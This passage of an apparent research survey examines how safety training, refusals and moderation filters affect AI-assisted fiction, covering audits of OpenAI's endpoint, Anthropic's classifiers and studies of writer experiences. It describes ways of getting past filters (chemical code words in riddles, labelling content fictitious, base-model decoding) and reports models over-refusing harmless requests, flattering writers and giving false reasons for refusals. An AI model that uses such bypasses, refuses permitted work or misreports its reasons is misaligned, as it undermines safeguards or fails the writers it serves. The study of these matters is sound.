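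But other results don't fit. Loyal paragons lost slightly more points (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), though no safety rule forbids loyalty. The ranking of models is also weak evidence. Yi and colleagues point out that the Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained, did badly as villains given their high rank in general chat, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse. Seven models were tested both with and without reasoning. Averaged over the two settings, the scores of the two Claude models in this group fell by about 0.7 points from paragons to villains, but so did the score of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The other four fell by 0.5 to 0.6.

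A shortage of villains in the training text can't explain the main drop. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, but egoists (27.5%) were more common than paragons (23.6%). Schemers may be harder to write. Maeve says one thing and wants another, and the scene has to convey both, whereas Begbie can say what he means. If so, a model with no safety training would have the same trouble.

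The study can't settle the question because it compared finished models from different companies, which differ in size and training data as well as in safety training. It included no base models. The judge was also a language model and could have been stricter with some kinds of character than with others. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

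### Versions that differ less

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, took a LLaMA-7B model already trained on example answers and trained it further with four methods, using a mixture of general preference and safety data. PPO uses a reward model, like the standard method of refusal training. DPO learns directly from pairs of replies, and KTO from single replies marked good or bad. ORPO combines pairs of replies with more training on example answers.

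The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt to measure variety. The table shows results at a temperature of 1 on prompts from outside the training collections. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Overall variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 58.1% | 0.536 | 0.288 |
| PPO | 17.9% | 0.536 | 0.302 |
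| DPO | 11.0% | 0.522 | 0.261 |
| KTO | 28.6% | 0.500 | 0.195 |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 0.559 | 0.308 |

After PPO, the model answered less than a third as many of the harmful requests as before, with no loss of variety on these prompts. The KTO model was less safe than the PPO model, and its variety of meaning fell by a third. A large gain in safety therefore doesn't have to come with a large loss of variety, which seems to depend more on the training method than on how much safety improves.

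The overall score can also hide a loss in variety of meaning. Replies from the model trained with KTO had more varied wording than the starting model's, but less varied ideas. DPO and KTO reduced variety of meaning on all four sets of test prompts, and PPO reduced it on two.

PPO had a different drawback. It raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1.4% to 5.2% on one test set. That might be worse for a novelist than a little repetition.

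These results don't isolate the effect of safety training, because every method used the same mixture of safety data and ordinary preferences. They also don't include any variety the model had already lost when it learned from example answers. The model dates from 2023, and the tasks were mostly general instructions, plus a set of summaries, so the effect on long stories could be different.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, came closer to isolating the cause. They trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-8B on 80,000 examples each, 60,000 of which were the same. For the other 20,000, one version got additional ordinary instructions and the other got safety examples in English, so any consistent difference between the two versions should come from that quarter of the training data.

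Both versions then answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A judging model picked the more helpful answer or declared a tie. It picked the version without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Because ties were possible, the second figure doesn't mean that safety training improved the answers. The loss of helpfulness was clearest in English, the language of the safety examples, as one would expect if those examples caused it.

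Yoon and colleagues also compared four larger models that companies had already released with edited copies of the same models. The edit removes a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing, and leaves most other abilities intact. On the hardest set of questions, safety training made the models less helpful mainly because they refused more. On the other two sets, the original and the edited copy refused about equally often in most cases, but the judge still found many of the original's answers less helpful. Those answers tended to contain less usable information and to cover less of the topic. Three people checked about 100 comparisons each, and they picked the same winner as the judge in 88–93% of the cases where neither called a tie.

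If this carries over to fiction, a safety-trained model might agree to write a scene but leave out much of the detail. The operator may want that in a scene where an apprentice mixes poison, but not in one where she washes her brother's body for burial. Tests that count refusals would miss these omissions because the model still writes the scene.

Still, a story can gain from leaving out information that would usually improve an answer to a practical question. Researchers could give the two Qwen versions the same opening chapters and ask readers to choose between the continuations without knowing which model wrote each one. That would be a much better test of safety training than another comparison of finished assistants.

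### Removing sexual content while the model writes

Another experiment suggests that a model can write less about sex without writing worse in general. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a model of 1.6 billion parameters that predicts each token with the help of "prototypes". A prototype is a learned pattern that stands for a group of similar passages in the training text. The model gives every possible next token a score, which is a sum:

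score = Σ (activity of prototype i × how strongly prototype i favours the token) + remainder

The sum covers only the few prototypes active at that point. A higher score makes the token more likely. With a keyword search, the researchers found 86 prototypes, out of 16,384, that favoured sexual words. Without changing the weights, they added −5 times these prototypes' contribution to the score as the model wrote. The original contribution was still in the sum, so the net effect was −4 times the original. If the prototypes had raised a word's score by 0.5, they now lowered it by 2, and the odds of that word fell by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. Other words these prototypes favoured also became less likely, so the method did more than ban a list of words.

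A judging model compared 50,000 pairs of passages, written with and without the change. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the scores for quality were almost the same (1.010 and 1.003). By contrast, strong steering had made the models trained partly on 4chan text much worse at predicting ordinary English.

However, the average is of little use for judging the most explicit passages, because only 555 of the 50,000 original passages got the highest score for sexual content. A full-point drop in quality in all of them would have lowered the average by just 0.011. The model also had no refusal training, so the experiment tests a different way of removing content from the one used in models trained to refuse. And a general quality score doesn't measure whether a story includes a sex scene that its plot has been building toward.

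### What writers notice

Writers also run into model habits that are less obvious than refusals. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) looked for five of them in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, including moralizing (adding a lesson nobody asked for) and tone policing (softening the emotion or language of a text). They held 24 writing sessions, one for each combination of four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) and six topics. Three topics were dark, such as a serial killer, and three were harmless, such as making breakfast. In each session they tried to provoke the habits. To provoke moralizing, for instance, they said they wanted the hero to realise that only a lie could save the day.

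The three researchers rated the results themselves, and a majority found moralizing in six sessions and tone policing in five. They suggest that such habits are often by-products of safety training. If so, one would expect more moralizing on dark topics, such as serial killers, than on harmless ones, such as breakfast. Yet five of the six cases came from the harmless topics. With so few sessions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't support safety training as the cause but doesn't rule it out either.

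Tone policing was most common in folktales, where it appeared in three of six sessions. The test was a request to rewrite a character's dialogue in slang. A model might avoid slang here because it has learned how folktales usually sound, rather than because of safety training.

Flattery was by far the most common habit. The researchers found it in 22 of the 24 sessions, although they often disagreed about how much praise was too much. Training on people's preferences could easily produce it. Flattery may harm a novel more than an occasional sermon, which the writer can delete, because it may keep the writer from ever learning that a chapter is boring.

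Refusals don't always annoy writers. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests from their own work, for help with planning, drafting and revising. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o refuse every request, in several tones, to find out whether refusals could make writers think about when to rely on AI. Each refusal included an explanation of what an AI can't do, an argument that the request was inappropriate and suggestions for three other activities, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting.

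Some writers welcomed the refusals. One had planned only to touch up the model's text, but decided instead to look for experiences that would make the work more realistic. Others found the refusals disruptive, especially when they already knew what they wanted. One writer feared that people who were refused at the very start, when their ideas were still unclear, might "give up easier". Writers were least willing to accept refusals of technical tasks such as looking up facts or correcting grammar.

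Writers reacted differently to the wording of refusals. One who saw the model as just a tool felt that the argument about inappropriate requests was "scolding", while another found it caring. They agreed more about structure, and wanted a refusal to include both a reason and an alternative. This gives some support for replacing flat refusals with explanations and safer versions, as OpenAI and others have tried to do.

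All the requests in the study were harmless, so it doesn't measure how much safety refusals hinder writers. A writer who can't get help with an outline can still write one, and may enjoy it, but a suggestion to visit a café won't help someone who has spent weeks on a war novel and can't get the battle written. The participants had also agreed to spend two or three hours discussing refusals with researchers, so they were probably more patient than someone trying to finish a chapter.

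### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy for predictable stories is a higher temperature. Janiak and colleagues think it can largely make up for the variety lost in post-training, and all their models gave much more varied answers at a temperature of 1 than at 0.1. But West and Potts still found the preference for the number 7 after adjusting the temperature, and Rios-Sialer cites research in which higher temperatures added more incoherence than novelty. Howard and colleagues found that higher temperatures also make refusals less reliable, so an operator who raises the temperature to get more varied scenes may also get more forbidden ones.

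Developers could also stop after training on example answers. In three of the four combinations of game and model size that West and Potts tested, the version trained only on example answers ranked second, behind the base model. The examples would have to include plenty of refusals, though. The starting model that Janiak and colleagues used had learned only from ordinary examples, and it answered 58% of the harmful requests in the table.

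More training might help models portray villains better. Yi and colleagues have more than 50,000 other annotated portrayals that developers could use, but few are of villains, and the researchers didn't test whether training a model on them would improve its portrayal of Maeve.

Wang and colleagues found a way to use the base model's variety without accepting all of its bad prose. Their method, BACo, runs a base model and its post-trained version side by side and chooses between them as the text grows. One version works like this:

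1. Both models predict what comes next.
2. If the next word is a function word, such as "the" or "and", the post-trained model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the software checks how much probability the base model gives to its favourite token. If this is below a threshold, the base model writes the next word.
4. If it is above the threshold, the post-trained model writes.

The software switches between models only at the end of a word. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the story has reached "The apprentice hid the vial inside the". If the base model's most likely continuation has a probability of only 12%, many hiding places are plausible, and the base model picks one. After "Once upon a", "time" is almost certain to come next, so the post-trained model writes it. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the words, which makes the text more varied and usually less polished. An operator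 could set it high for brainstorming and low for a final draft.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on instructions, dialogue and creative writing. For long texts, they measured the variety of plots, emotional arcs and wording. Their best version did 21.3% better than the strongest competing method on a combined measure of variety and quality, and human judges supported the result. Unlike most of the evidence on post-training, these tests included long stories.

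The method needs access to both the base model and the post-trained model. Companies that sell closed models rarely publish the base versions, so only they could offer the method for those models. It also lets the base model, which was never trained to refuse anything, write at the points where the story could go in many directions. In a bedroom scene, one of those points may decide whether the scene becomes explicit. The post-trained model would then continue from the base model's words well past the opening of the reply, and its refusal training is strongest at the opening. An operator who used the method for fiction would probably need a separate filter to check the result.

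## Audits of filters that check prompts and outputs

Refusal training makes a model decline most but not all forbidden requests, so many operators add a separate filter that checks the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. Operators can measure its errors on real traffic, but outsiders can only submit text and record the results. Researchers have done this with television scripts, encyclopedia articles and game designs.

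### Scores and thresholds

A filter of this kind is usually a classifier that gives each text one score per category. Developers can send text directly to OpenAI's classifier, which is called the moderation endpoint. Each score is the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text breaks OpenAI's policy. The endpoint flags the text if any score exceeds the threshold for its category. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested the endpoint in late 2023, when it had eleven categories, including violence, sexual content and harassment.

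Mahomed and colleagues estimated each category's threshold from 269,578 results by looking for the highest score that didn't lead to a flag and the lowest score that did. The threshold was about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.24 for sexual content involving minors and only about 0.01 for instructions on self-harm.

Such differences make sense if some misses are worse than others. Suppose that a score p is the true probability that a text is forbidden, that a miss does harm M and that a false alarm does harm F. Blocking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which works out as

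p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. A threshold of 0.62 treats a false alarm as about 1.6 times as harmful as a miss. OpenAI may have chosen its thresholds another way, and its scores may not be accurate probabilities, but one would expect a lower threshold for self-harm instructions than for violence in general.

The table shows how moving the threshold affects both kinds of error in a hypothetical filter that checks 1,000 passages, 50 of which are forbidden.

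| Threshold | Forbidden passages blocked | Miss rate | Permitted passages blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 2 of 950 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 35 of 50 | 30% | 10 of 950 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 44 of 50 | 12% | 40 of 950 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 49 of 50 | 2% | 140 of 950 | 14.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks 15 more forbidden passages and 8 more permitted ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks only 5 more forbidden passages, but 100 more permitted ones. Catching the last few forbidden passages usually means blocking the most permitted ones for each one caught, because hard-to-recognise forbidden passages get about the same scores as many harmless ones.

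The operator also decides what happens after a filter flags a prompt or output. In late 2023, ChatGPT wrote out its whole reply before it showed the result of the check. It then left the text alone, highlighted it in orange with a warning, or removed it and showed a red notice. A user could therefore read a whole scene before ChatGPT removed it. AI Dungeon eventually sent flagged requests to a different model instead.

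### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company first lists permitted and restricted subjects in plain language. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that guides Claude's training. A language model then generates example prompts and replies for each subject, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the reply for harmful content after every token and stops it if the score gets too high.

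Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a successful attack on its prototype filter, and none of the roughly 183 active testers got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and most of that traffic must have been harmless.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. Among those that kept false alarms on public test sets acceptably low, they picked the one that caught the most attacks. With a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The guarded model blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.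 With the prototype's broader constitution, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that reduces the computation needed for filtering. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score while the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

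The table compares this design with three others that the team tested. One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
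| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the progress when they contrast their 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and two of the other designs flagged less than the final one. The weakness counts are also uncertain, since the rate of 5.1 per million comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

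The reduction in compute is much clearer. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 tests, the new one would add less than 1%, although the models differ too much for an exact figure. This doesn't contradict the proof by Ball and colleagues, which doesn't rule out a good filter for a particular model.

Two features of the new design should help with fiction. First, its classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. In one attack on the older design, a user posed a riddle in which poetic names stood for chemicals, so the reply seemed harmless by itself. If the apprentice's recipe calls for "moonwater", the word could be pure fantasy or a code word that the user defined in the prompt, and only a classifier that reads both texts can distinguish the two. Second, Anthropic trains the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so a single alarming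 word is unlikely to stop a scene.

Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more for questions about chemistry, which a novelist writing a thriller about a nerve agent is likely to ask. Weapons are still an unusually easy subject to filter, because a novel hardly ever needs working instructions for making one. Sex and violence are harder because novels use them all the time, so a filter has to separate acceptable passages from unacceptable ones.

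### A hundred television shows

Mahomed and colleagues began their audit during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, after ChatGPT had repeatedly refused to write scripts for them. They used the first seasons of 100 shows from a 2019 list of the most watched on IMDb, a film and television database. The shows included *Friends* and *Game of Thrones*, and their first seasons had 1,392 episodes in total.

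The researchers collected up to three summaries of each episode. The short ones, from IMDb, had a sentence or two, and the medium ones came from Wikipedia. For 528 episodes, they also had a long summary by IMDb users, often scene by scene. They replaced most names with labels such as "Character A" to keep the models from recalling the episode. For each of the 3,309 summaries, they asked GPT-3.5 twice and GPT-4 once for a long script with substantial dialogue. For comparison, they found real scripts from 81 of the shows. The endpoint didn't always give the same result for the same text, so they submitted each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

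The endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69.1% of the real ones. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) rounds these figures to nearly 20% for the generated scripts and nearly 70% for the real ones. The figure for real scripts could easily be off by ten percentage points because there were only 81 of them. GPT-3.5 wrote at least one flagged script for 96% of the shows.

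The gap between real and generated scripts could be due to length rather than the models writing milder television. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged 576 in a trial run, so a real script was about 20 times as long and had more chances to be flagged. If every stretch of 576 words had an independent 18.6% chance of a flag, about 98% of the real scripts would have had at least one. Submitting the real scripts more often may have widened the gap further, if a single flag in 60 tries was enough to count.

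When the prompts were summaries, the endpoint in most cases flagged the scripts more often than the prompts, so the models added violence or other sensitive material that the prompts hadn't spelled out. A filter that checked only prompts would have missed it. With the long summaries, however, the endpoint flagged the prompts more often than the scripts that GPT-4 wrote from them. GPT-4 may have softened these stories or been unable to fit every fight into a short script. The researchers didn't check the scripts' quality or how closely they followed the summaries.

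Violence got by far the highest scores. The five shows with the largest share of flagged scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, each with more than 45%. All but *Game of Thrones* are about superheroes.

The endpoint flagged scripts with higher age ratings more often, but it also flagged many scripts for younger viewers. It flagged 71% of the real scripts rated TV-14 (unsuitable for children under 14) and 50% of those rated TV-PG (unsuitable for younger children). OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT from age 13.

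To separate the effects of genre and age rating, Mahomed and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results for GPT-3.5. One episode can belong to several genres, so the table shows how much each genre changed the chance of a flag with the age rating and the other genres held constant.

| Genre | Change in chance of a flag (percentage points) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Drama | +25.7 | 1,128 |
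| Animation | +24.8 | 38 |
| Science fiction | +23.0 | 356 |
| Horror | +22.3 | 138 |
| Crime | +17.4 | 465 |
| Fantasy | +11.9 | 230 |
| Thriller | +9.0 | 600 |
| Romance | −0.1 | 306 |
| Mystery | −8.3 | 553 |

Romance made no difference, perhaps because GPT-3.5 already avoided sex scenes. The real scripts scored relatively high for sexual content, while the generated ones scored low. The figure for animation comes from only three shows, including *South Park*, and mostly reflects high harassment scores, so it is a result about rude comedies, and a gentle cartoon might not be flagged at all.

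Some of GPT-4's own replies also contained objections. The researchers searched for "copyright" and two phrases typical of refusals, and found 43 matching replies, 34 of which still included a script. The reply to a summary of the first episode of *Sex Education* contained an apology that the material might be explicit, followed by a script called "Undercover High".

The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, but its results don't show whether ChatGPT would have hidden them or displayed them with a warning, as it did with some flagged replies. Sorelle Friedler, one of the audit's senior authors, therefore overstated the result when she told Penn Engineering that this 69% "wouldn't make it through the content filters".

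Many of the flags were correct under OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI described the violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes a superhero fight. For the violence flags at least, the audit is better evidence that the category is too broad for drama than that the classifier misreads scripts.

### Monitoring OpenAI's filter after the audit

Within weeks of the audit, OpenAI replaced the endpoint version that Mahomed and colleagues had tested, and outsiders could apparently no longer run the old one. The team's first tests of the replacement showed major changes. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's main version was a newer one that also checked images. No one seems to have repeated the television audit, so its flag rates apply to ChatGPT in 2023 and may differ greatly from what a scriptwriter would see today.

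Friedler and her colleague Danaë Metaxa then helped set up regular monitoring. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, from gun policy to censorship in China. They sent the articles to OpenAI's endpoint every week, and every two weeks they asked language models to repeat each article word for word.

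The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the articles, and 81.5% of its flags were for violence, so the newer version still seemed to define violence broadly. It flagged descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Among the language models, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, but Dai and colleagues also found changes that it hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, although just two articles accounted for this rise.

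Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers sent some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that article in the regular rounds. An audit that tries each text once can therefore miss a refusal that happens most of the time.

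The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. For example, it called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat, but it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

These rates don't apply to stories, because repeating an encyclopedia article is very different from writing fiction. The unannounced changes are more relevant, because a novel can take a year to write. A model that continued a war story in March might refuse to write the next battle in September, and the writer couldn't tell whether the new scene or a change to the system caused the refusal.

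### Warnings about restricted books

Language models now rarely refuse questions about controversial books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* put 17 questions about each of 400 books to six American and Chinese models in February 2026. Half of the books, including *Lolita* and *Gender Queer*, had drawn formal objections in American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies were refusals (0.07%), and 27 of these were about the restricted books.

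The models instead warned readers with phrases such as "mature content", which appeared in 44.6% of the replies about restricted books and 33.3% of those about the others. The models also seemed to overstate how many of the restricted books contain sexual content. They mentioned it in 87.5% of the replies about these books, but the researchers estimate that only about 65% of the books have any.

The researchers conclude that content policy has shifted from refusals to warnings. However, they have no earlier measurements, so they can't show that models used to refuse more often.

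The researchers identified warnings by searching for keywords, so they may have counted some answers that contained no warning. The largest gap between the two groups of books, 19 percentage points, was on a question that asked why a book had been challenged or restricted. A correct answer would often include a word like "explicit". When the question asked directly for the most controversial or explicit scenes, the gap disappeared.

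All the questions were about existing books. A model that discusses *Lolita* with a teacher may still refuse to write a new chapter of it.

### Story puzzles blocked as hacking

Requests for new stories can still be blocked, sometimes by filters that have nothing to do with fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested more than 30 AI models on tasks from interactive story design, such as dialogue trees, puzzles and maps. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because Anthropic's safeguards classed them as "violative cyber content", a category for material that could help hackers. Two of the prompts asked for puzzles, one for a system of rules and one for a plot that fits an existing outline. Several further attempts got the same result.

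OpenAI's image model, GPT Image 2, refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Because of its filter, the grading model, Claude Sonnet 5, also refused to rate a puzzle by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under two of its four sets of instructions.

Four refusals are a lot for a test this small. Text models had to answer at least 44 prompts, so up to 9% of Fable 5's prompts triggered the cyber filter. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for Anthropic's weapons filter, which covers other subjects and processed ordinary traffic. Puzzles about locks, codes and secret doors probably resemble hacking more than most conversations do.

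Fable 5 still came second in the overall ranking, which rates the quality of the designs. A writer who chose a model from the ranking alone wouldn't learn that the model might refuse to help with a puzzle.

Some of the models' other refusals disappeared when Koenitz and colleagues tried again or added that the content was fictitious. This helps honest writers, but a dishonest user can add the same words, which matters more for a filter on dangerous facts than for one on gore.

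### Refusing to write like Stephen King

*ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT began refusing to write in a famous author's exact style, offering a piece with the author's "broad qualities" instead. When the news site Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT offered an original one built on "small-town dread". It also refused to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style.

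Keverenge describes the change as a limit on copying living authors, but Moon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that it also covers dead ones. Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026) uses Hemingway, who died in 1961, as its example.

This rule is apparently meant to reduce OpenAI's legal risk, since the company faces several copyright lawsuits. It protects other authors and OpenAI itself, whereas a ban on gore is supposed to protect readers. It also restricts a story's style rather than its events. A writer who wants a parody of Hemingway could presumably still ask for short sentences, few adjectives and a plot about fishing, so the rule may block authors' names more than their styles.

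### What outside audits can't measure

An outsider who sees a refusal often can't tell which rule caused it. The map of the mental hospital might have broken a rule about self-harm, violence or escaping from custody, and OpenAI would have to correct each rule differently. Asking the model why it refused doesn't settle which rule it was, as GPT-4.1's complaints about length show.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request. Sometimes the form of the reply is a clue. Some of Dai and colleagues' requests to GPT-5 returned an error code and a fixed message, which suggests a separate filter. ChatGPT's offer of small-town dread was so specific to the request that the model probably wrote it. But an operator can set a filter to return a friendly, well-written message. The distinction matters for fixing the problem because a filter is much easier to adjust than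 a model.

Misses, where a filter allows forbidden text, are the hardest errors to count. Television scripts, Wikipedia articles, library books and game puzzles are acceptable in most settings, so audits that use them mainly measure how often a system blocks acceptable text. To measure misses, auditors would need forbidden text and the operator's exact rules. Operators most want to catch sexual content involving minors, but producing or collecting test examples of it is illegal in many countries. Anthropic's testers looked for misses, but they were trying to break the filter, so their results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

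Auditors could instead read a random sample of the passages that a filter let through. If they read 3,000 and found nothing forbidden, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was forbidden (0.999^3000 is about 5%). At a rate of one in 50,000, a 500-passage story would have about a 1% chance of containing a forbidden passage. To confirm a rate that low with the same confidence, auditors would have to read about 150,000 passages and find nothing forbidden. Only the operator has enough real stories for this, and the people who wrote them may not want anyone to read them.
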